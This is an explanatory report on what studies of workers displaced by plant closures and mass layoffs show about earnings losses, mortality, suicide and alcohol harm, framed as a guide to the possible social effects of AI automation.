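# What displaced worker studies predict about social harm from AI automation

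## What is a displaced worker, and how is the harm of job loss measured?

A displaced worker is someone who loses a job because the employer closes, moves or cuts positions, not because of anything the worker did. Economists first followed such workers to learn what happened to their pay. Later researchers linked similar employment records to death registers, court files and marriage records to study whether losing a job also shortens lives, breaks up couples or leads people into crime.

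In the United States, the official count of displaced workers comes from a household survey the government has run every two years since 1984. It covers people aged 20 and over who say they lost or left a job because their plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work, or their employer abolished their position or shift. People who quit for a better job or were fired for misconduct do not count. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) reports that between 2023 and 2025, 3.3 million people lost a job in one of these ways after holding it for at least three years, and another 4.1 million lost a job they had held for less time. Of those who had held their job for at least three years, 33 percent named a closure or move as the cause, 44 percent an abolished position and 23 percent a shortage of work.

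Most research relies on plant closures and mass layoffs. A plant closure is the shutdown of a whole workplace, which can be an office or shop as well as a factory. A mass layoff is a large cut in one employer's workforce, and most researchers set the threshold at 30 percent. Closures provide the cleanest evidence, but only a minority of displaced workers lose their jobs in them.

### Why a simple comparison misleads

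Unemployed people die younger than employed people. *Inequalities in US Life Expectancy by Area Unemployment Level, 1990–2010* cites a comparison that put the mortality risk of the unemployed at 2.4 times the normal level in the United States and 1.4 times in Germany. Those ratios don't isolate the harm done by unemployment, because illness can also make people lose their jobs. Economists call this reverse causality, which means that the outcome being studied causes the job loss, as when an arrest ends a job.

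Heavy drinking and drug use can also precede job loss. Airagnes, Lemogne and colleagues (2019), in *Alcohol, tobacco and cannabis use are associated with job loss at follow-up*, asked 18,879 working people in France about their habits and checked a year later who was still in work. About 6 percent were not. The odds of having stopped work were 1.92 times as high among people with problem or dependent drinking as among mild drinkers, and 2.68 times as high among people who used cannabis at least monthly as among those who had never used it. These gaps remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, general health and depression. They counted people who had quit, so their measure of job loss is broader than displacement, but the results show that some of the heavy drinkers in a survey of the unemployed would have been drinking heavily before they lost their jobs.

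The same difficulty arises in measuring harm to mental health. Leinonen, Mäki and Martikainen (2017), in *Trajectories of Antidepressant Medication before and after the Onset of Unemployment*, traced the prescriptions of 28,000 Finns for up to four years before and after a first spell of unemployment. In most groups, antidepressant use rose faster than among the employed in the years before the job ended, and then fell during unemployment, except among people who moved in and out of work. They concluded that most of the association is due to selection, meaning that people in worse health are more likely to lose their jobs. Dread of an expected layoff could still explain some of the early rise. A Norwegian study they cite found its largest effect while workers were anticipating job loss.

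Selection is not always the main explanation. In a Dutch sample of 55,415 people, *Disentangling the association between alcohol consumption and employment status* found that unemployment of six months or more raised the risk of binge drinking, and also of giving up alcohol altogether, while binge drinking had only a weak effect on unemployment. The direction of causation seems to differ by country and outcome, so researchers cannot assume it in advance. A third factor, such as poor self-control, might also lead a man both to lose his job and to be arrested, without either event causing the other.

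Closures and mass layoffs largely solve this problem. When a whole workplace shuts, careful and reckless workers alike lose their jobs, and the employer doesn't choose whom to dismiss. In a mass layoff the employer has some choice, but far less than in an ordinary dismissal. In *The Effect of Job Loss and Unemployment Insurance on Crime in Brazil*, Britto, Pinotti and Sampaio (2022) explain that a mass layoff does not depend on any single worker's criminal behaviour, or on a private crisis that affects that worker's job and conduct at once.

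### The standard design, step by step

*Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) set the template that most of the field still uses. It drew on Pennsylvania tax records of the quarterly earnings of 5 percent of the state's workers from 1974 to 1986. Employers reported these earnings, so the data did not depend on workers' memories.

"Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers" began with people born between 1930 and 1959 who had been with the same employer for at least six years by the start of 1980. These workers had something to lose, and their long records gave a reliable measure of their normal earnings. Excluding people born before 1930 kept early retirement from distorting the results.

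Next they looked for workers who had left a firm in serious trouble. The records did not give the reason for leaving, so they counted a worker as displaced if the firm's employment in the year after the departure was at least 30 percent below its peak in the late 1970s. This included firms that had closed. A few of these workers had surely quit or been fired for cause, but most had not.

They then needed a comparison group of similar workers who were not displaced, to estimate what would have happened without the job loss. They used people who stayed with one employer through 1986 and adjusted for age and sex. Later researchers usually match workers one to one. In *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries*, for example, Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2023) paired each displaced worker with someone of the same sex, in the same industry and year, with similar age, tenure, employer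 size and earlier earnings.

Finally, the follow-up lasted up to six years after the job ended, long enough to include pay in the next job. A short follow-up would mostly measure the cost of looking for work.

### Difference-in-differences

To turn these records into an estimate, researchers use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time among displaced workers with the change in the comparison group. In an invented example, a warehouse closes, and its workers had been earning slightly less than similar workers elsewhere.

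| Average yearly earnings (invented) | Before | Five years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers | $40,000 | $34,000 | −$6,000 |
| Comparison group | $42,000 | $46,000 | +$4,000 |
| Gap between the groups | −$2,000 | −$12,000 | −$10,000 |

The difference-in-differences estimate of the harm is $10,000, which is the $6,000 fall in the displaced workers' earnings plus the $4,000 rise that everyone else got and they missed. The $6,000 fall alone understates the harm because it leaves out the missed rise. Comparing the two groups only after the closure gives $12,000, which is too high because $2,000 of that gap already existed.

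The Pennsylvania figures follow the same pattern. Workers who lost their jobs at the end of 1981 had averaged $21,868 a year in 1974–79 and earned $19,759 in 1986, in constant dollars. Stable workers' earnings rose from $24,672 to $27,767 over the same period. The estimated loss is the difference between these two changes, about $5,200 a year, and more than half of it is earnings growth that the displaced workers missed.

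The estimate depends on what economists call the parallel trends assumption, that the two groups' earnings would have moved in step without the layoff. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check whether the groups moved in step before the layoff. In Pennsylvania they did until a few years beforehand, when the earnings of the workers who would later lose their jobs began to decline, partly because of temporary layoffs. By the last quarter before separation, their earnings were about $1,000 below the expected level. The comparison therefore needs a baseline from well before the layoff. In the working-paper version of *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992) calculated that their estimate would have been nearly 50 percent smaller if they had used only one year of earlier earnings.

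With many workers losing jobs in different years, researchers fold all these comparisons into one equation:

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + βxᵢₜ + Σₖ δₖDᵏᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the earnings of worker i in quarter t, αᵢ is the worker's permanent characteristics, γₜ is whatever affects all workers in that quarter, xᵢₜ is age and sex, and εᵢₜ is chance. Dᵏᵢₜ equals 1 if the worker lost the job k quarters earlier and 0 otherwise, so δₖ is the effect k quarters after displacement. Negative values of k capture the fall in earnings before the layoff. The same equation can measure social harm if earnings are replaced with an outcome such as a criminal charge or a hospital stay. Difference-in-differences remains common in this literature, according to *Estimating Treatment Effects in Panel Data Without Parallel Trends* (2026).

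### Where the design can go wrong

The 30 percent rule misclassifies many separations. Birinci, Park and See (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Impacts of Job Displacement*, used data most researchers lack, Canadian forms on which employers must state why each job ended. About 45 percent of the separations the rule flagged were only changes of employer number after mergers and reorganisations. Of the genuine separations, roughly half were layoffs and a quarter were quits. Earnings fell by 28 percent on average across everyone who left, but by 54 percent for workers who were laid off and 22 percent for those who quit. The rule therefore probably understates the harm to people who were laid off.

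Birinci and his co-authors also found that shrinking firms let their less productive workers go first. This brings back some of the selection bias that researchers try to avoid by studying mass layoffs. The bias matters more for social outcomes than for pay, since a worker whose drinking has begun to show may well be among the first to go.

The choice of comparison group can change the estimated loss a great deal. In their Pennsylvania study, Jacobson and his co-authors required comparison workers to stay with one employer throughout. Bertheau and colleagues found that a rule of this kind can double the estimated loss, presumably because it selects, with hindsight, people whose careers went smoothly. Jacobson and his co-authors also made a choice that lowered their estimate. About a quarter of the departing workers never showed earnings in the state again, and the study dropped them because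 it could not distinguish the jobless from those who had moved away. Counting their earnings as zero would have made the losses about 15 percentage points larger.

### Counting everyone at the firm

An intent-to-treat estimate avoids selection by measuring the effect on everyone at a firm that cut jobs, whether or not they were dismissed. *The effect of plant closure on crime*, by Rege, Skardhamar and colleagues, compared unmarried Norwegian men under 40 who worked in plants that later closed with similar men in stable plants. The men from the closing plants were 14 percent more likely to face a criminal charge, and the two groups had not differed before the closures. *Job Displacement and Crime*, also by Rege, Skardhamar and colleagues, counted as displaced only the men who left during a mass layoff. Those men already had somewhat higher charge rates before the layoff, and finer matching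 did not remove the gap, so the estimates had to rely on difference-in-differences.

The intent-to-treat approach understates the harm to dismissed workers because it averages over everyone at the firm, including those who kept their jobs. Suppose a firm dismisses 40 of its 100 workers, and dismissal raises a person's chance of a hospital stay by 5 percentage points. Averaged over all 100, the rise is only 2 points. Dividing by the share dismissed (2 ÷ 0.4) recovers the 5, but only if the layoff did not harm those who stayed, and it often does. In Pennsylvania, workers who kept their jobs in distressed firms lost about a fifth as much in earnings as those who left.

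### Large percentages of small numbers

Studies of social harm usually report a relative effect, the percentage change from the baseline rate among comparable workers who did not lose their jobs. The absolute effect is the number of extra cases. When an outcome is rare, a large relative effect can mean few extra cases. In the Norwegian mass-layoff study, displacement raised the likelihood of a property crime by about 60 percent in the year of the job loss, compared with about 20 percent for criminal charges overall. But property crime started from a much lower baseline, and the absolute increases were small and similar across types of crime.

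A large relative effect and a small one can produce the same number of extra cases. In a hypothetical example, if 5 in 1,000 men would face a property charge in a normal year, a 60 percent rise adds 3 cases per 1,000 displaced men. If 30 in 1,000 would face a traffic charge, a 10 percent rise also adds 3. The relative effect helps in judging whether job loss is a serious cause of the outcome, while a town expecting layoffs would need the absolute effect.

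### Following people or comparing places

The designs so far follow individual workers. Area-level studies instead compare places with heavier and lighter job losses, and they have a long history in research on crime and death rates. They are weaker than individual-level studies at establishing cause. In Brazil, the homicide rate rose from 18.5 to 30 per 100,000 people between 1991 and 2017 while male employment fell from 78 to 66 percent. Britto and colleagues point out that these could be separate long-run trends, or that violence could itself depress the economy. They add that offenders are a tiny fraction of any population, so local averages may not reveal an effect on something as rare as murder.

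Area-level studies have the advantage of comparing whole towns, so they can detect harm that reaches both displaced workers and their neighbours, such as a collapse in local hiring or in the tax revenue that pays for clinics. Studies that compare displaced workers with their neighbours cannot detect this shared harm, and that limitation matters for any very large wave of layoffs.

### The lasting earnings loss

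The best-established finding in the field is that displaced workers lose earnings. Five years after losing their jobs, the Pennsylvania workers were earning about 25 percent less than they would have in the old job, and there was little sign of further recovery after the third year. Jacobson and his co-authors put the lifetime loss at roughly $80,000 per worker in 1987 dollars if the gap lasted until retirement. Most of that loss came from lower pay in later jobs, and time spent unemployed could account for at most about a quarter of it. Workers who had left firms that were not shrinking recovered within three to five years, probably because many of them had chosen to leave.

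For a long time it was hard to say how far this holds elsewhere, because researchers in different countries used different rules. Published estimates for France alone ran from 16 to 36 percent. Bertheau and colleagues applied the same rules to seven countries. They studied workers aged 50 or under who had been in the job for at least three years, at workplaces of at least 50 people that shrank by 30 percent or more, and they matched each worker with a comparison worker.

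| Country | Earnings loss after one year | Earnings loss after five years | Fall in employment after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 18% | 12% | 4 points |
| Sweden | 20% | 11% | 4 points |
| France | 20% | 12% | 6 points |
| Austria | 39% | 22% | 9 points |
| Portugal | 35% | 24% | 17 points |
| Italy | 40% | 28% | 18 points |
| Spain | 46% | 33% | 16 points |

Earnings losses persist in every country studied, but a Spanish worker loses nearly three times as much as a Danish one. Most of the difference comes from whether people work again. Among workers who lost jobs in 2010, between 15 and 25 percent of those in Spain, Italy and Portugal had not returned to work five years later. The countries with the smallest losses also tend to have the most generous welfare states, though any conclusion about living standards is speculative. Danish or Norwegian results are therefore a poor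 guide to social harm in countries where displaced workers lose far more.

Researchers disagree about why pay stays low after a job loss. In the European data, moving to employers that pay everyone less accounts for a large part of the wage loss, from 35 percent in Spain to all of it in Portugal. In *Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses*, Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2020) found that such moves explained only 11 percent of the earnings loss in Washington State around the 2008 recession. They pointed instead to lost skills or the loss of a job that suited the worker unusually well.

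Average losses are also raised by a minority of workers who lose far more than the rest. Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusters and Casualties*, built a separate comparison for each worker who lost a job in West German closures between 2000 and 2005. The most common loss over five years was about three months' pay, and nearly a quarter of the workers gained, but a minority had catastrophic losses. Age, sex, education and other recorded traits explained less than 20 percent of the variation. Time out of work seems to be part of the explanation. Fallick, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2025), in *Job Displacement and Earnings Losses*, found no average loss among people who moved quickly to a new job, and large, lasting losses among those who spent long periods jobless. Losses also depend on the state of the local economy and the size of the layoff. Cederlöf (2025), in *Reconsidering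 the Cost of Job Loss*, found permanent losses in Sweden after mass layoffs but not after smaller ones.

Earnings losses in the Pennsylvania study differed less by age than one might expect. Five years after losing their jobs, workers born in the 1930s had lost 26 percent of their earlier earnings and those born in the 1950s had lost 32 percent. But that sample included only people who earned something every year, and the European comparison stopped at age 50, so we can learn little from either study about the many older workers who never find another job. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 73 percent of long-serving displaced Americans aged 25 to 54 were back in work in January 2026, compared with 57 percent of those aged 55 to 64 and 39 percent of those aged 65 and over.

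## Does losing a job shorten workers' lives?

The Pennsylvania men who lost long-held jobs in the early 1980s also died younger than similar men who kept theirs. In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) linked the payroll records used in the 1993 earnings study to the Social Security Administration's national death records. Their estimates remain the strongest American evidence that job loss itself raises the risk of death.

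### The Pennsylvania men

Sullivan and von Wachter studied men born between 1930 and 1959 who had the same main employer every year from 1974 to 1979, at a firm with at least 50 workers. They left out women because too few in the records had held one job that long to give meaningful results. They used the 30 percent rule from the earnings study to decide which departures between 1980 and 1986 counted as displacement, which gave 7,256 displaced men and 14,317 others. Men who left their firms in other circumstances stayed in the comparison group. This was cautious, because some of them had probably lost their jobs too, and including them narrows the gap between the groups.

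The researchers then counted deaths anywhere in the United States up to 2006, including those of men who had moved away. Before the layoffs the two groups looked fairly similar. Men in both groups were in their late thirties on average in 1979, and the displaced men had earned about 6 percent less. The groups differed more by industry, with 29 percent of the displaced men coming from steel, compared with 12 percent of the others. The table gives their death rates before adjusting for such differences.

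| Period | Displaced men (deaths per 1,000 a year) | Comparison group (deaths per 1,000 a year) | Relative gap | Extra deaths per 10,000 men a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–93 | 5.151 | 3.670 | 40% | 15 |
| 1994–99 | 8.114 | 7.053 | 15% | 11 |
| 2000–06 | 11.909 | 10.270 | 16% | 16 |

The relative gap in death rates shrank by more than half after the first period, but the number of extra deaths hardly changed because the men were older and their baseline death rate was much higher.

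### The hazard model

To allow for the differences between the groups, Sullivan and von Wachter modelled the mortality hazard, which is the chance of dying in a given year for someone alive at its start:

ln[pᵢₜ / (1 − pᵢₜ)] = βxᵢ + δDᵢₜ + χₐ + φₜ

pᵢₜ is the probability that man i dies in year t, given that he survived the year before. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of death, which keeps the predicted probability between 0 and 1. Dᵢₜ equals 1 once the man has lost his job in a mass layoff and 0 otherwise, so δ is the effect of displacement. The term xᵢ describes his working life in 1974–79, mainly how much he earned and how much his earnings varied. χₐ is the effect of his age in year t, and φₜ is the effect of anything that raised or lowered everyone's recorded death rate that year, including changes in how completely the government recorded deaths. Each man has one observation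 per year and none after he dies.

The estimate of δ, the effect of displacement on the log odds of death, was 0.170 for 1980 to 2006. Death in any one year is rare, so this means displaced men were about 17 percent more likely to die each year. Controlling for each man's industry, earnings growth and quarters without work barely changed the estimate.

Mortality rose sharply soon after the layoff, by more than the average suggests. The next table shows the estimates by time since the layoff for men from manufacturing firms. Estimates for men from other industries did not differ significantly. The last column gives the exact conversion of each coefficient.

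| Years since the layoff | Coefficient | Increase in the chance of dying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 133% |
| 2–3 | 0.69 | 99% |
| 4–5 | 0.33 | 39% |
| 6–10 | 0.19 | 21% |
| 11–15 | 0.07 | 7% |
| 16 or more | 0.13 | 14% |

Sullivan and von Wachter describe the rise in displaced men's death rate as 50 to 100 percent just after displacement and 10 to 15 percent twenty years later. They read the coefficients as percentages, which works well for the long-run figures but understates the first-year one. The first-year figure is also imprecise because it rests on few deaths. At the comparison group's death rate for 1987–93, about 27 of the 7,256 displaced men would have died in an ordinary year, so even a doubling amounts to a few dozen deaths.

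### Extra deaths and lost years

In the comparison group, 37 in 10,000 men died each year in 1987–93. If displaced men would otherwise have died at that rate, a rise of 50 to 100 percent means 18 to 37 extra deaths per 10,000 men a year. The true number was probably somewhat lower, because the men were younger when the layoffs happened. Twenty years later, about 103 in 10,000 would normally die each year, so a rise of 10 to 15 percent means 10 to 15 extra deaths. The number of extra deaths per year therefore falls far less than the percentages suggest.

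Sullivan and von Wachter also used a version of the model that estimates extra deaths directly, and got 12 a year per 10,000 displaced men between 1980 and 2006. The risk is small in any one year, but over 25 years it adds up to roughly 3 extra deaths per 100 displaced men.

Sullivan and von Wachter estimate that a man displaced at 40 loses 1.0 to 1.5 years of life expectancy. In one version of the calculation, he could expect to live to 75.2, compared with 76.7 if he had kept his job. The youngest men in the sample were only 47 when the death records ended, so the estimate assumes that the proportional increase in death rates seen at the oldest ages would last for the rest of the men's lives. The estimate is an average, so it could equally reflect many men who each lost a little time or a few who died decades early. Men who lost their jobs near retirement age showed little effect.

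Sullivan and von Wachter accept that their results may overstate the average effect of displacement, because Pennsylvania went through a severe recession in the early 1980s. Men who worked in the state every year from 1980 to 1986 had a smaller long-run increase in mortality, of 7 to 9 percent, so part of the overall effect came from men who stopped working or moved away.

### Deaths miscounted as layoffs

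In payroll records, a worker's earnings stop whether he dies or is dismissed, so someone who dies in the year his firm shrinks looks like a displaced worker.

Even a few such cases can badly distort the comparison. In an invented example, a firm with 1,000 men dismisses 300 of them, and 4 of the 1,000 die that year from causes unrelated to the layoff. One of the four had been dismissed, and the other three would have kept their jobs. Because the records count those three as departures too, they show 303 departures with 4 deaths, a rate of 13 per 1,000, and no deaths among the 697 who stayed. Displacement would wrongly appear to have raised mortality.

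Sullivan and von Wachter dealt with this by dropping every man who died in the year of his firm's mass layoff. But this also removes men whose deaths the layoff caused, such as those who killed themselves or had a fatal heart attack within weeks of losing their jobs. The risk of death appears highest soon after a layoff, so their estimate of the average effect is probably too low.

They also made an intent-to-treat estimate, which does not depend on knowing who was dismissed. In the year of a mass layoff, the log odds of death rose by 0.25 among all men who had worked at the firm in 1979. About 30 percent of them lost their jobs, and dividing by that share gives 0.84 per displaced man, almost the same as the first-year estimate in the main analysis. This division assumes that the layoff did not harm the men who stayed. Comparisons of men from the same firm give that assumption some support.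 If the men who stayed had also been dying at higher rates, the displaced men's excess mortality would have been smaller in these comparisons, and it was not.

The intent-to-treat estimates for later years are similar in size to the main results, but neither the estimate for years 1 to 15 nor the one for year 16 onwards is statistically distinguishable from zero. The evidence for a spike in deaths around the layoff is therefore stronger than the evidence for a lasting rise of 10 to 15 percent.

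Another worry is that employers dismissed the sick first. Most firms in the Pennsylvania sample were unionised or laid people off by seniority, which left managers little room to choose. If managers had still singled out unhealthy workers, the effect on mortality should have been weaker at firms that dismissed a larger share of their workers, because those firms could be less selective, but it was not. However, Sullivan and von Wachter write in one place that mortality rose among men who left outside mass layoffs and in another that it did not.

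Selection does look like a problem in other American data. *The effect of job loss on health* uses physical measurements taken in 2006 and 2008 from people in the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of older Americans. People who had been laid off had worse readings than those who had kept their jobs, while people whose employer had closed did not. One would expect this pattern if employers tend to dismiss less healthy workers. But the gap remained after the researchers matched people on their earlier health and on how likely they had thought they were to lose their jobs. Another possible explanation is that being picked for dismissal does more harm than losing a job alongside everyone else.

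### Sweden and Finland

Eliason and Storrie avoided the selection problem by studying plant closures in Sweden in 1987 and 1988. Sullivan and von Wachter report that the Swedish men who lost their jobs had excess mortality for up to four years, and that controlling for detailed information on their earlier health and occupation did not change the estimates. The Swedish study therefore supports the early rise in deaths but gives less support to an effect that lasts for decades. Swedish workers also keep public health care when they lose a job, and they lose much less of their earnings than displaced Pennsylvanians did.

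The Finnish evidence is mixed, even though most of it comes from the deep recession of the early 1990s, when unemployment rose above 20 percent. According to *A Systematic Review on Health Resilience to Economic Crises*, Martikainen and colleagues found that unemployed Finns were more likely to die than employed ones, but that the gap was smaller in 1994, during the recession, than in 1989. Mortality was lower among people from workplaces that had closed or shrunk sharply than among people from stable ones. When few people are out of work, the unemployed include many who were already ill or drinking heavily, but they look more like everyone else when a fifth of the workforce is unemployed.

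*The association between unemployment and mortality* (Junna, Moustgaard and colleagues, 2020) followed 275,738 residents of Finland from 1990 to 2009 and grouped those who became unemployed by whether their workplace was stable, shrinking or closed. The researchers concluded that selection explains part of the excess mortality among the unemployed. After closures, deaths from heart disease and other physical illnesses were lower than in the comparison group, although deaths from some other causes still rose.

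The largest Finnish study did find an overall effect. Zellers, Azzi and colleagues (2024), in *Causally-informative analyses of the effect of job displacement*, followed 590,823 private-sector workers aged 25 to 55 until the end of 2020. Of these, 114,257 lost their jobs between 1990 and 1994 in closures or in layoffs of at least half the workforce. After adjustment for age, sex, education and family circumstances, the displaced workers had a 17 percent higher mortality hazard between 1990 and 2000, and a 9 percent higher hazard over the full thirty years.

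About 16 percent of the whole Finnish sample died in those thirty years, so a 9 percent higher death rate means roughly 130 extra deaths per 10,000 displaced workers, or about 4 a year. That is about a third of the Pennsylvania figure. The Finnish sample included women, who die at lower rates and for whom displacement had a smaller effect.

An effect of this size is easy to miss in a smaller sample or a shorter follow-up, which may be why earlier Finnish work found nothing. But selection could also explain some of the effect. Zellers and colleagues had no information on the workers' health before they lost their jobs. Adjusting for the characteristics they did have reduced the excess mortality in the first decade from 26 to 17 percent, and adjusting for earlier health might have reduced it further. The risk also varied by year of job loss. It was highest for people displaced in 1990 and 1991,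 while people displaced in 1994 had no excess mortality. Employers may have been choosier about whom to lay off early in the recession, when fewer firms were failing, or the first workers displaced may have faced the longest spells without work. We cannot distinguish between these explanations from the mortality estimates alone.

*In sickness and in health* (Gathmann, Huttunen and colleagues, 2025) also uses Finnish records, to study couples. It estimates 1,100 extra deaths for every 100,000 displaced men. The men themselves account for 60 percent of these deaths, or 66 per 10,000 displaced men, and their spouses account for the rest. Women's job losses had no comparable effect.

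### Brazil

Most of this research covers older, long-serving workers in rich countries. Amorim, Britto and colleagues (2024), in *Job Loss, Unemployment Insurance, and Health*, linked employment, hospital and death records for formal workers across Brazil from 2002 to 2018. They matched each person who lost a job in a mass layoff with a similar worker who did not. Laid-off men had 23 percent higher mortality over the following period of up to eight years, and their yearly chance of a hospital stay rose by a third. The increase began within the first year.

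The Pennsylvania sample included only men with at least six years in one job. In Brazil, deaths rose among workers of all ages, lengths of service, and levels of pay and education, so the effect does not depend on losing a job held for many years. But about half of the rise came from accidents and violence, which cause twice as large a share of deaths in Brazil as they do worldwide, so the rise might be smaller in a country with fewer murders.

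Job loss had no measurable effect on Brazilian women's health, although they lost slightly more of their labour income than men did over four years (39 percent against 36 percent). Together with the Finnish results, this suggests that men account for most of the deaths that follow job loss. The Pennsylvania study left women out, so it can't be used to compare the sexes.

### A weaker American design

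The most recent American estimate comes from Yu, Kezios and colleagues (2025), *Layoff experience in adulthood and all-cause mortality among US adults, 1979-2022*. They first presented it as a conference abstract, and the *American Journal of Public Health* published the study on April 16, 2026, according to Public Health Watch's *Layoffs, up 50% in U.S., linked to higher risk of early death*. The study uses the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979, which has followed a group of Americans born between 1957 and 1964.

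Yu and colleagues counted how many jobs each of 7,234 people had lost to layoffs between 1979 and 2012, then looked at who died between 2012 and 2022. Of these people, 1,514 had been laid off once and 537 two or more times.

| Layoffs, 1979–2012 | Increase in mortality hazard | 95% confidence interval | Extra deaths per 10,000 people a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 23% | 0% to 51% | 19 |
| Two or more | 30% | 4% lower to 77% higher | 33 |

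The intervals are wide, and the one for repeated layoffs is consistent with no effect. The study's design is a bigger weakness than its sample size. It compares people who were ever laid off with people who never were, and it includes ordinary layoffs in which the employer chose whom to dismiss. A Bureau of Labor Statistics analysis of the same survey found that people were more likely to die by 58 if, at age 25, they smoked daily, were obese, had health problems that limited their work or had worked fewer than 45 weeks in the year. Some of those traits probably also make a layoff more likely. Yu and colleagues adjusted for differences between the groups, but they could adjust only for what the survey measured.

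The American study could also understate the harm because it leaves out anyone who died before 2012. That includes people laid off in the 1980s or 1990s who died soon afterward, when the risk should have been highest. Its 23 percent figure matches the Brazilian one for men, but the Brazilian figure covers only the first eight years after a mass layoff, while a layoff in the American survey may have happened three decades earlier.

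### Workers who died before the layoff

Most studies of displaced workers include only people who were alive and employed at the time of the layoff, as Zhang and Leung point out in *Revisiting Job Loss and Mortality*, a project still in progress. Researchers can check whether displaced workers and the comparison group had similar trends in earnings or hospital stays beforehand, but they cannot do this for deaths, because nobody in the sample died before the layoff. If workers at failing firms were in poorer health all along, their higher mortality afterwards would look like an effect of losing their jobs.

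Studies could also underestimate how much job loss raises mortality. Some workers may fall ill during the anxious months before a closure and die or leave before it happens, and a sample that begins with the layoff misses them.

Zhang and Leung address this problem by studying everyone who worked at a firm two years before its mass layoff, including those who left before it. They link these workers to Social Security death records across 30 states, which lets them compare death rates before the layoff as well as after it. They have not yet reported results.

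Amorim and colleagues compared everyone employed at Brazilian firms that would later have a mass layoff with similar workers at firms that would not. Death rates in the two groups moved in parallel until the layoffs, so the higher mortality afterwards does not seem to continue an earlier trend.

The Pennsylvania study only partly answers the objection. Its intent-to-treat estimate starts with men employed in 1979, before the layoffs, so it does not depend on who survived until the dismissals. But Sullivan and von Wachter present no estimates for the years just before a firm's layoff. They do, however, compare displaced men with other men from the same 1979 employer, which removes lasting health differences between firms' workforces. In that comparison, the effect held up at about 20 percent over 1980 to 2006, but it was about 10 percent over 1987 to 2006, with a margin of error that included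 zero.

The objection therefore applies most strongly to the long-run estimate. Workers who had always been less healthy would die at a somewhat higher rate every year, which could be mistaken for a permanent 10 to 15 percent increase, but their deaths would not jump in the year of the layoff.

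## Does job loss lead to suicide, heavy drinking or drug deaths?

Deaths rise most in the first year or two after a layoff, so suicide and drinking are obvious causes to check. In Denmark, which has the most detailed evidence on what displaced workers die of, suicides and alcohol deaths both rose after job loss, but heart disease and strokes killed more of the men than either suicide or alcohol did.

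### Causes of death after Danish plant closures

*Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation* (Browning and Heinesen, 2011) uses registers covering everyone in Denmark from 1980 to 2006 to identify 33,070 men aged 20 to 60 whose private-sector workplaces closed between 1986 and 2002. The men worked full-time, had been in the job for at least a year and had no unemployment three to four years before the closure. Men with short spells of unemployment closer to the closure were still included, because a failing plant may already have been sending people home.

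The comparison group came from plants that were not shrinking. For each man, Browning and Heinesen estimated the probability p that he worked at a plant about to close, given 56 characteristics such as age, earnings, industry and earlier hospital stays. They gave each comparison man a weight of p / (1 − p). A 20 percent probability gives a weight of 0.25 and a 5 percent probability gives about 0.05, so the men most like the displaced workers count most. After weighting, the two groups had the same rate of earlier hospital stays for alcohol-related disease. They also had similar rates of earlier suicide attempts, which the researchers left out of the weighting as a check.

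The table shows how much more common each outcome was among the displaced men, with time measured from the closure. An asterisk marks an estimate that chance could explain.

| Outcome | Year of closure | First 4 years | First 10 years | First 20 years | Extra cases per 10,000 men in 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | +84% | +36% | +17% | +10% | 36 |
| Death from circulatory disease | +139% | +54% | +21% | +16% | 21 |
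| Suicide | +331% | +86% | +28%* | +13%* | 5 |
| Suicide or suicide attempt | +95% | +43% | +18%* | +6%* | 8 |
| Death from alcohol-related disease | +182% | +62% | +8%* | +15%* | 5 |
| Hospital stay, alcohol-related disease | +70% | +30% | +28% | +23% | 14 |
| Hospital stay, mental illness | +61% | +31% | +25% | +20% | 26 |
| Death or hospital stay, traffic accident | −3%* | +20% | +24% | +12% | 9 |

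The fourfold rise in suicide in the first year is based on only 15 deaths, so the true rate could be from 1.6 to 11 times the comparison group's. The four-year figure is more reliable. Over that period, 35 of the displaced men killed themselves, compared with about 19 expected at the comparison group's rate. From the fifth year on, their yearly suicide rate was no higher than the comparison group's, but hospital stays for mental illness were still more common among them after 20 years.

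Circulatory disease accounted for more than half of the extra deaths in the first four years, but hospital stays for it barely rose. Browning and Heinesen suggest that stress mainly harms men who were already vulnerable, by worsening heart attacks and strokes they would have had anyway. Many of these men also die before they reach a hospital.

Deaths over four years rose by a fairly similar percentage in each age group, but older men had many more extra deaths. There were about 8 extra deaths per 10,000 displaced men aged 20 to 39, 34 per 10,000 among those in their forties and 102 per 10,000 among those aged 50 to 60. Deaths over four years rose by 58 percent where unemployment was above 9 percent, and by 19 percent elsewhere.

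Denmark is a mild test of the effects of job loss because most of the men found new work immediately. Their earnings were down 13 percent in the year of the closure and 8.5 percent ten years later.

### Starting to drink, drinking more and dying of drink

There is much better evidence on whether displaced workers who already drank heavily get worse, and on whether more displaced workers die, than on whether they take up heavy drinking. People often treat these three questions about job loss and alcohol as one.

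The alcohol-related diseases in the Danish study, such as alcoholic liver disease, mostly follow years of abuse, so new drinkers can't explain why these deaths nearly tripled in the year of the closure. Browning and Heinesen think the early deaths were mainly among men who already had a drinking problem. Between the fifth and tenth years, displaced men died of these diseases slightly less often than the comparison group, as one would expect if the closures had brought some deaths forward.

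In years 11 to 15 after the closure, the displaced men's yearly death rate from alcohol was 60 percent higher than the comparison group's. Some of the men who died may have started drinking heavily after the closure, since heavy drinking can take a decade or more to kill. But the excess had disappeared again by years 16 to 20, so this is weak evidence that job loss causes new cases of alcoholism.

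Swedish closures had similar effects. *Job loss is bad for your health*, by Eliason and Storrie, followed workers for 12 years after closures in 1987 and 1988 and found more hospital stays for alcohol-related conditions among both men and women. Stays for self-harm and traffic accidents rose only among men. Browning and Heinesen report the Swedish increase in alcohol-related stays as 105 percent, compared with 28 percent over ten years in their own study. The difference is too large to be due to chance, and nobody has explained it.

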